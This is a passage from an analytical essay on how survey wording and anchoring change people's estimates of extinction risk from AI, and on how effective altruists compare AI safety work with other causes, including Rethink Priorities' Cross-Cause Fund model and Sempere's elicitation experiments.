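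Other results are harder to explain by scale alone. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was about five times as high for AI as for nuclear war, and about seven times as high for nuclear war as for engineered pathogens. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance of existential catastrophe, a somewhat broader idea than extinction. His estimate was 100 times as high for AI as for nuclear war, and much higher for pathogens than for nuclear war. AI ranked first in both sets of estimates, but if Ord had merely used a larger m than the superforecasters, all the ratios would have matched.

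A later project by the institute provides a sharper test. It brought together 22 people who were either worried or skeptical about AI. The worried group put the risk by 2100 at 25 percent, and the skeptics put it at 0.1 percent. Yet Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that both groups gave nearly 90 percent odds of AI surpassing people in almost all economically relevant work by 2100. Over the next 1,000 years, the worried group saw a 40 percent chance of extinction or some other very bad outcome from AI, and the skeptics saw a 30 percent chance. Skeptics who simply used small numbers for everything would not have said 30 percent. Much of the disagreement between the groups was a real one about when the danger would come.

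### From 5 percent to 1 in 15 million

The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, and their first answers looked much like those of the tournament's participants. It then asked people from the same sample a different version of the question, which listed ten events with known probabilities, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents filled in the X in "1 in X".

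| Group and format | Median chance of human extinction by 2100 | Median chance of extinction caused by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, in percent | 6% | 3% |
| Superforecasters, in percent | 1% | 0.38% |
| Public, in percent | 5% | 2% |
| Public, in odds with examples | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

The public's overall estimate fell by a factor of 750,000 and its AI estimate by a factor of 600,000. The ratio between them barely changed, with the AI median at 40 percent of the overall median in the first version and 50 percent in the second. Ratings of loudness behave the same way when the modulus changes. The comparison with loudness is loose, because these are medians for a whole group and extinction from AI cannot be more likely than extinction from all causes. Still, the share due to AI could have changed much more than it did.

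Evaluability offers one explanation. Karger thinks that people who give a low number often don't know the difference between 2 percent and 1 in 300,000. Few things in daily life are that rare, so they have nothing to compare 2 percent with. The list supplies a range, much as one sentence about distortion did for Hsee's CD changers. It lets people see that 2 percent is thousands of times the chance of dying from lightning. On this view, the second answers are closer to what they believe.

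The other explanation is *anchoring*, in which people are drawn toward numbers they have just seen. The lowest examples were extremely low, and people gave extremely low answers. When the institute repeated the exercise without the lowest examples, several people chose the lowest number still on the list. Karger suggests that they may be badly calibrated, or may only be trying to say that the risk is very low. The second reading is close to Yudkowsky's account of "five hundred years", in which people have an attitude and look for a number that expresses it.

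Karger gives the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. As Karger recalls, Khan said in an interview that she was an optimist about AI causing extinction, then put the chance at about 15 percent. That is more than twice the median expert's estimate of the chance of human extinction from all causes, although 15 percent would be optimistic for some other questions.

Because the Forecasting Research Institute changed the examples and the format together, the experiment cannot show which change lowered the answers. The odds format may have lowered them somewhat even without examples. A reader of the institute's announcement observed that 0.1 percent feels low while 1 in 1,000 feels high, although they are equal. People mostly see long odds in lotteries and percentages in close elections, so each format may suggest a different typical range. Asking the same people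 twice could also have lowered the answers, if some took the second question as a hint that their first answer was too high.

Separating these influences would take at least four groups, answering in either percentages or odds, each with or without examples. Varying the list would also help. If people are merely anchoring, a list that ends with car accidents should produce much higher answers than one that ends with presidents. Even then, a lower answer would not necessarily be more accurate, and nobody could check it because the true chance of extinction is unknown.

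### Would experts move as much?

An employee of the institute, replying to that reader in a personal capacity, argued that the format probably mattered less for tournament participants, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. This is plausible. Kestin and Soares (2026) found a similar pattern in how a talk affected people's estimates. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, they surveyed 89 people before and after a talk at Harvard about extinction from AI. Of the 15 who knew a little about the subject beforehand, nine raised their estimates. None of the ten who called themselves experts did, and eight of them gave the same answer as before.

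But a smaller shift could still be large. The reader replied that the employee would be right even if superforecasters moved by three orders of magnitude and experts by four, as they might. With those made-up shifts, the superforecasters' 0.38 percent would become about 1 in 260,000, and the experts' 3 percent would become about 1 in 330,000. Both would be close to the chance of dying from lightning, and the experts would no longer be the more worried group. When Rodriguez and Harris published their interview in September 2024, the institute had not yet tried the new format on either group.

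The tournament's briefing on AI also showed participants seven earlier forecasts, four of which were 5 percent. These may have pulled the experts toward their 3 percent, but they cannot have determined everyone's answer, because the superforecasters read the same briefing and arrived at a figure about one eighth as large.

In a post on the institute's plans, co-author Avital Morris writes that such small probabilities are hard to study because people usually ignore very unlikely events but give them too much weight when asked about them. To measure this, the institute planned to check whether top forecasters contradict themselves about tiny probabilities, and how accurate they are in simulated worlds where researchers know the answer. It was also testing new ways of asking, and suggested trying a method from psychophysics in which people see a comparison value (in effect a modulus), such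 as the risk from lightning, and say whether their own estimate is higher or lower.

Karger tried something like this on Luisa Rodriguez during the interview. Rodriguez first guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below 1 in a million. After hearing that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she reasoned that stings probably kill more people, because of allergies, and changed her guess to 1 in 70,000. The answer is about 1 in 50,000. The reference point raised her estimate, but she moved well past it toward the answer, whereas pure anchoring would have kept her closer to the lightning figure.

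One conversation is weak evidence, but Karger also described early results from a larger experiment led by Pavel Atanasov, with a few hundred participants so far, in which some ways of asking about low probabilities were producing more accurate forecasts than others. These methods are hard to apply to AI. Rodriguez could compare the risk from stings with the risk from lightning because she knew something about both, and her answer could be checked against death records. Someone who knows the exact risk from lightning may still have no idea whether extinction from AI is more or less likely. Karger hopes to approach such questions gradually, for instance by asking about the chance of dying from lightning in 50 years, where past records help but don't fully determine the answer.

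### AI alone and AI among other threats

Many polls don't ask for exact probabilities, but their answer choices can still act as a reference point. Kestin and Soares gave their audience seven ranges for the chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. The lowest was "under 5%", labeled very unlikely or impossible, and the next was 5 to 20 percent, labeled unlikely. Someone who put the chance at 1 in 30 million had to choose the same answer as someone who put it at 1 in 25. Someone with only a vague sense that the danger was unlikely could choose 5 to 20 percent because of its label.

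The audience's median answer was 40 to 60 percent before the talk and 60 to 80 percent after it. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers who could write any number gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The format can explain only part of that gap, because the audience had chosen to hear Nate Soares speak about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky, and were asked to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded.

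AI looks less prominent when people compare it with other dangers. In 2025 the World Economic Forum surveyed more than 1,300 experts from business, government, universities and civil society about the greatest risks of the next ten years. Extreme weather came first and "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" came fifth. Most of the worry about AI concerned jobs and military uses, and the report did not discuss human extinction. In a 2023 poll, Rethink Priorities asked Americans to pick the most likely cause of human extinction from a list. Forty-two percent chose nuclear war and 4 percent chose AI.

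A widely used polling question falls between the two types. It comes from a statement published by the Center for AI Safety in May 2023 and signed by hundreds of AI researchers and executives. The statement calls for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war." This comparison gives a reference point to readers who may not know what to think about extinction from AI, because most of them already regard pandemics and nuclear war as serious.

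The statement does not make readers compare the three risks, however. A person can agree with it while thinking that nuclear war is 100 times more dangerous than AI, since it does not rank the risks or specify what anyone should give up to reduce them. Students likewise judged Hsee's scarf with other scarves in mind and no coat in view. Mentioning nuclear war might also make the danger from AI seem far-fetched, because it is less familiar. A simple test would be to give half the respondents the statement without the ending that names the other risks.

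The polls that Kestin and Soares compare did not do this, because all of them used the full sentence. In July 2023, 70 percent of 1,001 US voters agreed with it. In 2024, about 40 percent of 273 Harvard undergraduates did. In March 2026, 93 percent of the audience at the Harvard talk agreed before the talk and 96 percent agreed afterward. Since the wording was the same, the differences must come from who answered, when, and in what setting. The results also show that naming pandemics and nuclear war doesn't guarantee agreement.

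The gap between the 93 percent and the 4 percent does not establish a preference reversal. Those who called AI a priority never said that it mattered more than nuclear war, so choosing nuclear war from a list would not contradict their earlier answer. A list that allows only one choice also doesn't show how close the choice was. Someone who sees a 21 percent chance of extinction from nuclear war and a 20 percent chance from AI will choose nuclear war and be counted among the 96 percent who did not choose AI.

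Even when people rank two risks differently, the reason may be that the question changed. The tournament's superforecasters thought nuclear war more likely than AI to kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 (4 percent versus 2.13 percent), but thought AI about five times as likely as nuclear war to kill everyone. These views are consistent, because a war could kill billions and still leave survivors. To test for a preference reversal, researchers would have to ask one random group about AI, another about nuclear war and a third about both, using the same question and outcome throughout. The evaluability hypothesis does not predict which risk would seem relatively greater when people judged both together. It predicts only that they would give more weight to whatever was hardest to judge alone, which may well be the probability.

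## Comparing causes and AI safety work side by side

Effective altruists try to do as much good as they can with the money and time they have. Many of them favor *cause prioritization*, which means deciding which problems should get resources by comparing what each could achieve. Their argument for making the comparison explicit goes roughly like this:

1. Projects differ greatly in how much good they do per dollar.
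2. People can't see the difference when they judge each project alone.
3. Anyone who wants to do the most good needs to see it.
4. So people should put projects on one scale and compare them before giving.

Ord defends the first premise in an essay for Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. He imagines a $40,000 budget for helping blind people, which could pay for one guide dog in the United States or more than 2,000 operations for trachoma, an eye infection common in poor countries. The comparison probably overstates the benefit of the operations, which mostly prevent further loss of sight rather than restore it. But even if each operation does 100 times less good than Ord assumes, together they still do 20 times as much good as the dog.

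The overhead experiments support the second premise, since donors who saw only one charity gave about as much to save two lives as to save five. The conclusion also requires the unstated assumption that the errors in the estimates are smaller than the differences between the projects. Ord's example can hold even if the estimates are off by a factor of 100, but a comparison involving AI safety may not.

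### An invented example

Suppose that a $10 million AI safety project would reduce the chance of human extinction by 0.001 percentage points. (The figures for the project and the charity below are invented.) With 8.2 billion people alive, the project would save 82,000 expected lives. A charity that saves a life for every $5,000 would save 2,000 with the same money. The project looks 41 times better, which few people would guess from "0.001 percentage points" alone. But if the estimated risk reduction is 100 times too high, the project would save only 820 expected lives, and the charity would be the better choice.

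The two are equally good when the reduction in risk is:

Δp = B / (c × N)

Here B is the budget, c is the charity's cost per life and N is the number of people alive. The result is about 0.000024 percentage points, or 1 in 4 million. A donor choosing between the charity and the project only has to decide whether the project does better than that. The comparison doesn't provide an estimate of the project's effect, so the donor still has to get one elsewhere.

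The number depends partly on how large the risk is to begin with. If the project removes one part in 3,000 of the risk from AI, it lowers a 3 percent risk by 0.001 percentage points. The median risk estimates from the forecasting tournament and the survey of the public would give very different reductions.

| Source of the estimate | Chance of extinction from AI | Expected lives saved by the project |
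|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3% | 82,000 |
| Public, in percent | 2% | about 55,000 |
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | about 10,400 |
| Public, in odds with examples | 1 in 30 million | about 0.1 |

The project beats the charity on both the experts' and the superforecasters' estimates. But when researchers changed how they questioned the public, the answers shifted by more than enough to put the charity ahead.

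The example counts only people alive today. Many effective altruists also count future generations, who would never exist if humanity died out, and conclude that preventing extinction should come first. Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, challenge that conclusion using standard population models, even while giving future people the same weight as present ones.

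### Asking researchers for ratios

Nuño Sempere of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute has tested whether researchers can make such comparisons directly. In *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* (NunoSempere, 2022), six researchers spent one to two hours each comparing 15 pieces of writing, from a forum comment to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory. Using an app that showed two pieces at a time, they estimated how many times more valuable one was than the other. One paper, with its value fixed at 1, served as a modulus.

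The researchers put the 15 items in fairly similar order but disagreed enormously about the ratios between their values. One researcher's answers implied that the best item was about 126,000 times as valuable as the worst, while another's implied about 4 trillion times. The jury awards showed a similar pattern. But private scales cannot explain the researchers' disagreement, because people who differ only in scale still give the same ratios.

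The researchers also contradicted themselves. Misha Yagudin's series of comparisons implied that one item was 2 × 100 × 2 = 400 times as valuable as another, but Yagudin put the ratio at 33 when comparing the two directly. Gavin Leech tried to be consistent and mostly was, but one of Leech's ratios was 10 when calculated one way and 50,000 when calculated another.

A reader of the results cited an essay arguing that many charities differ by at most 10 to 100 times, and probably by less than 5 times within a field. Leech defended the larger ratios, writing that a wiki stub has 100,000 times fewer readers than the book *Superintelligence*, is about an issue 1,000 times less important and makes 1,000 times fewer new points, a combined factor of 100 billion. Multiplying the ratios assumes that value rises in proportion to each. Another participant, Linch Zhang, admitted to having very little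 intuition for the value of research without thinking about it deeply.

The same year, Sempere tried a similar exercise on AI safety. In *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants* (Sempere, 2022), six researchers valued nine grants from Open Philanthropy, a large funder in the field. Five of them used both the app and a tree. In the tree, they compared each grant with a reference grant, then compared the reference grants with a year of work by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. With each method, they gave ranges that they were 90 percent sure contained the true value. In many cases, the same person's two ranges for the same grant did not overlap.

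After an hour's discussion, the ranges from different people mostly overlapped, but people whose ranges overlapped could still disagree about whether a grant might have done harm. For a grant to Oxford University for research on the global politics of AI, one person's final range was 0.1 to 1,000 and another's was −16 to 54. Sempere considers the convergence a weak sign of accuracy, because the researchers may have learned from each other or just given in to social pressure.

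For important decisions, Sempere recommends breaking a project's effect into steps. His quick example for the Oxford group assumes:

- a 12 percent chance that someone builds artificial general intelligence before 2030
- a 30 percent chance that this happens in Britain
- a 90 percent chance that DeepMind is the builder
- an increase from 50 to 55 percent in the chance that it goes well, thanks to the group

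Multiplying these gives 0.12 × 0.30 × 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.00162, a reduction in risk of about 0.16 percentage points. Sempere reports 0.081 percentage points, half as much, probably because he also multiplied by the initial 50 percent. Readers can find this slip because he shows the steps. They could not have found it if he had only stated that one grant is three times as valuable as another. When he replaced the single numbers with ranges and revised one of them, he got 0.52 percentage points. But the calculation still depends on the five-point improvement. Sempere calls his method of estimating it very crude, and could imagine a better estimate anywhere from under half a point to more than five.

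He has since lost some enthusiasm. In *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (NunoSempere, 2026), he introduces some older estimates by writing that he could no longer believe such work was worth the effort. His reason is how funding institutions behave, not the uncertainty of the numbers.

### Models that compare whole causes

In 2023, the research organization Rethink Priorities released a model to compare AI safety with very different causes. The model expressed the value of work on global health, animal welfare and extinction risk in the same unit, equivalent to years of healthy human life per $1,000. Users entered a range of possible values for each uncertain quantity, and the model sampled from those ranges 150,000 times.

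Even with that many draws, the average value of work on extinction risk swung between positive and negative from one run to the next when the model included a long future. It became stable only after billions of draws. The work made no difference in most draws, so the average was determined by the few in which it saved an enormous future population or backfired and destroyed one. Rethink Priorities concluded that the model was inadequate for definitive comparisons.

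It nevertheless considered the alternative worse. By its estimate, only 2 percent of the resources that effective altruists spent on setting priorities in 2025 went to comparing projects across causes. Without a model, Rethink Priorities argues, people have to keep moral views, risk preferences and estimates in their heads all at once, and end up relying on whatever is most salient. In May 2026 it launched the Cross-Cause Fund, which divides donations among causes according to a newer model. In simplified form, each recipient's score is:

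S = Σ (w_t × I_t)

Here I_t is the good that the recipient does in period t, and w_t is how much that period counts. The last of the six periods starts 500 years from now, and almost any weight above zero on it gives work on extinction risk a huge score. Rethink Priorities uses 14 *worldviews*, or sets of assumptions about animals, risk and the future, so that no single choice like this decides everything. Five of them, with 30 percent of the total weight, exclude everything more than 100 years away. The final split is a compromise among all 14.

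At launch, 46 percent of the money went to animal welfare. When a reader asked whether this made sense given progress in AI, Marcus Davis of Rethink Priorities said the model already reduced the value of all work outside AI safety by 40 percent. Davis chose that figure after informally asking several people, some of them at AI labs. But raising the reduction to 90 percent would not send much more money to AI safety, because other assumptions, such as attitudes to risk, also limit AI safety's share.

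Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* warns that small changes in how extinction risk is divided among AI, biological threats and nuclear war can shift a significant part of the money. It would be hard to know which guesses matter without building a model, and donors still lack a full account of which ones do. In November 2026, Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* still described a detailed sensitivity analysis as in preparation.

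### Is joint evaluation more reliable?

Hsee thought that comparing options side by side can sometimes make people's judgments worse. He and his colleagues described a shopper choosing between two speakers, one of which is uglier but sounds slightly better. In the store, the shopper can hear the difference and buys the ugly one. At home, with no other speaker to compare it with, the shopper no longer notices the better sound but still sees the ugly speaker every day. Judging each speaker on its own would have better predicted what living with it would be like.

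Hsee and Zhang (2004) called the general problem *distinction bias*. People who compare options overestimate how much the difference will matter to someone who gets only one of them. Anvari and colleagues (2021) repeated two of the experiments and got mixed results.

Distinction bias is a better objection to comparing speakers than to comparing charities. Donors don't use what they pay for themselves, and saving five lives is better than saving two even if a donor would feel equally good about both. The bias could still mislead donors about differences that have little effect on anyone, such as a few percentage points of overhead.

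Li and Hsee (2019), in *Beyond Preference Reversal*, add that in joint evaluation people give more weight to attributes they can justify relying on. An employer who compares two candidates may therefore pay less attention to their looks. But the attributes that are easiest to justify aren't always the most important, and a donor might choose a project with a small, well-documented benefit over a long shot because the choice is easier to defend.

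Sher, McKenzie and colleagues (2022), in *Rational Choice in Context*, question whether a preference reversal has to involve a mistake. A reversal involves a mistake only if people have the same information both times and there is a correct ranking of the options. A second option can provide new information. A student who sees a dictionary with 20,000 entries learns something about how many entries dictionaries have, and can reasonably offer less for one with 10,000. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, report that people often find it reasonable to respond differently to different descriptions of the same thing, and that arguments do little to change their minds.

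The legal scholar Cass Sunstein concludes in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* (2018) that neither separate nor joint evaluation is reliable, and that the better one depends on the goal. Separate evaluation has the weakness Hsee found, but people who compare two options may give too much weight to a difference that hardly affects anyone's life.

*On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* (Conversable Economist, 2018) summarizes an example from Sunstein with two good causes, protecting dolphin breeding grounds and improving the detection of skin cancer in farm workers. People who saw only one cause expected more satisfaction from helping the dolphins, and would pay about the same for either. People who saw both strongly preferred to help the farm workers. The comparison made them think about humans and animals together, but they could not learn from it how much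 a dolphin matters. Rethink Priorities also compared humans with animals, and gave animals nearly half the money.

### Steering the comparison

Whoever chooses what an option is compared with can influence how good it looks. Jian (2025), in *Preference Ordering and the Epistemic Peril of Comparison*, imagines a snobbish buyer who thinks a Jaguar is expensive enough to be a status symbol, but only because the alternative is a very cheap Kia. Without the Kia, the Jaguar loses its appeal. Similarly, a mediocre AI safety project could look excellent next to a useless one.

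Avoiding comparison would not solve this, because sellers can manipulate separate evaluation too. Sunstein points out that they can show buyers the good features that are easy to judge and present the bad ones in a form that few people understand. It would help to compare each project with several fixed benchmarks, or with the worst and best projects known, since a range helped Hsee's students more than an average did. Sunstein thinks that considering all the relevant options together would be much better still under the right circumstances, but often isn't feasible.

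Comparison can also favor work that is easy to measure. Rethink Priorities acknowledged that its 2023 model favored projects that were easy to quantify and could not assess attempts to improve how institutions make decisions. The Cross-Cause Fund includes only recipients whose cost-effectiveness Rethink Priorities can estimate, so causes without an estimate get no money from it, even though they may be cost-effective. In November 2026, the fund still did not cover climate change.

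Rethink Priorities replies that intuition has the same faults, but they are harder to see. Someone who dislikes a model's result can find the assumption that produced it and change it. Rethink Priorities also concedes that a single recommended split can look more certain than it is, and that many similar splits are probably just as defensible.

One reader of the launch announcement objected that a model with perhaps hundreds of subjective choices will reflect the leanings of the people who make them, and that half of the research team had been strong advocates of work on animal welfare. Davis disputed this description of the team and asked critics to point to specific inputs that looked wrong. Critics can do this because the inputs are published, but people with enough time to check them all would have little need for the fund.

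### What real donors do

Most of the evidence that comparison changes giving comes from imaginary donations. Karlan and Wood (2017), in *The Effect of Effectiveness*, studied real donations by adding scientific evidence about a program's results to a charity's fundraising letters. On average, this didn't change giving. Previous large donors gave more, and previous small donors gave less. But the letters described only one charity, so donors still had nothing to compare the evidence with.

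In *Boosting the impact of charitable giving with donation bundling and micromatching*, Caviola and Greene (2023) asked people to name a favorite charity and then showed them an alternative that experts recommended as highly effective. Most people who had to choose only one chose their favorite, but many were willing to split the gift when they could. The researchers then set up a website, Giving Multiplier, which adds money to gifts that donors split this way. Splitting sends more money to effective charities because donors can still support their favorite. A donor who only wanted to save the most lives would usually give everything to the more effective charity.

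Donors to the Cross-Cause Fund do not have to compare causes themselves. Webster, in *Cross-Cause Fund*, reports that the fund paid out more than $700,000 in its first round, following the model's recommended split. The money came from people who had sought out a fund that compares causes, so the payout is little evidence of whether a comparison would change anyone else's mind.
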